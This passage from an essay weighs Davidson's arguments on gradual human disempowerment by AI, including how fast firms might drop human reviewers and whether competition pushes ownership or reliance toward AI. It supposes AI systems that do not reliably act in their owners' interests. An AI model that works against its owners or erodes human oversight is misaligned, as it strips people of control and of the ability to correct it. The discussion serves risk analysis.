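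Critics can reply that even the fast estimates leave time to act. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that a gradual loss of control would be easier to understand as it happened, and that people, with AI to help them, could respond much better then than they can now. A period of 8 to 15 years is long enough for most governments to pass a law that binds every competitor. The reply is weaker if conversion takes two or three years, or if competing countries cannot agree on a rule.

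Davidson also questions what firms would lose by giving up oversight. He sees no reason why competition would push people to hand ownership to AI systems, since an owner can compete by letting AI make as much money as possible without ever checking in. On this view, Ledger could dismiss every reviewer and still pay its profits to its human shareholders. He is much more sympathetic to the argument if AI still does not reliably serve its owners, because competition would then push firms to depend on systems that do not act in their interests.
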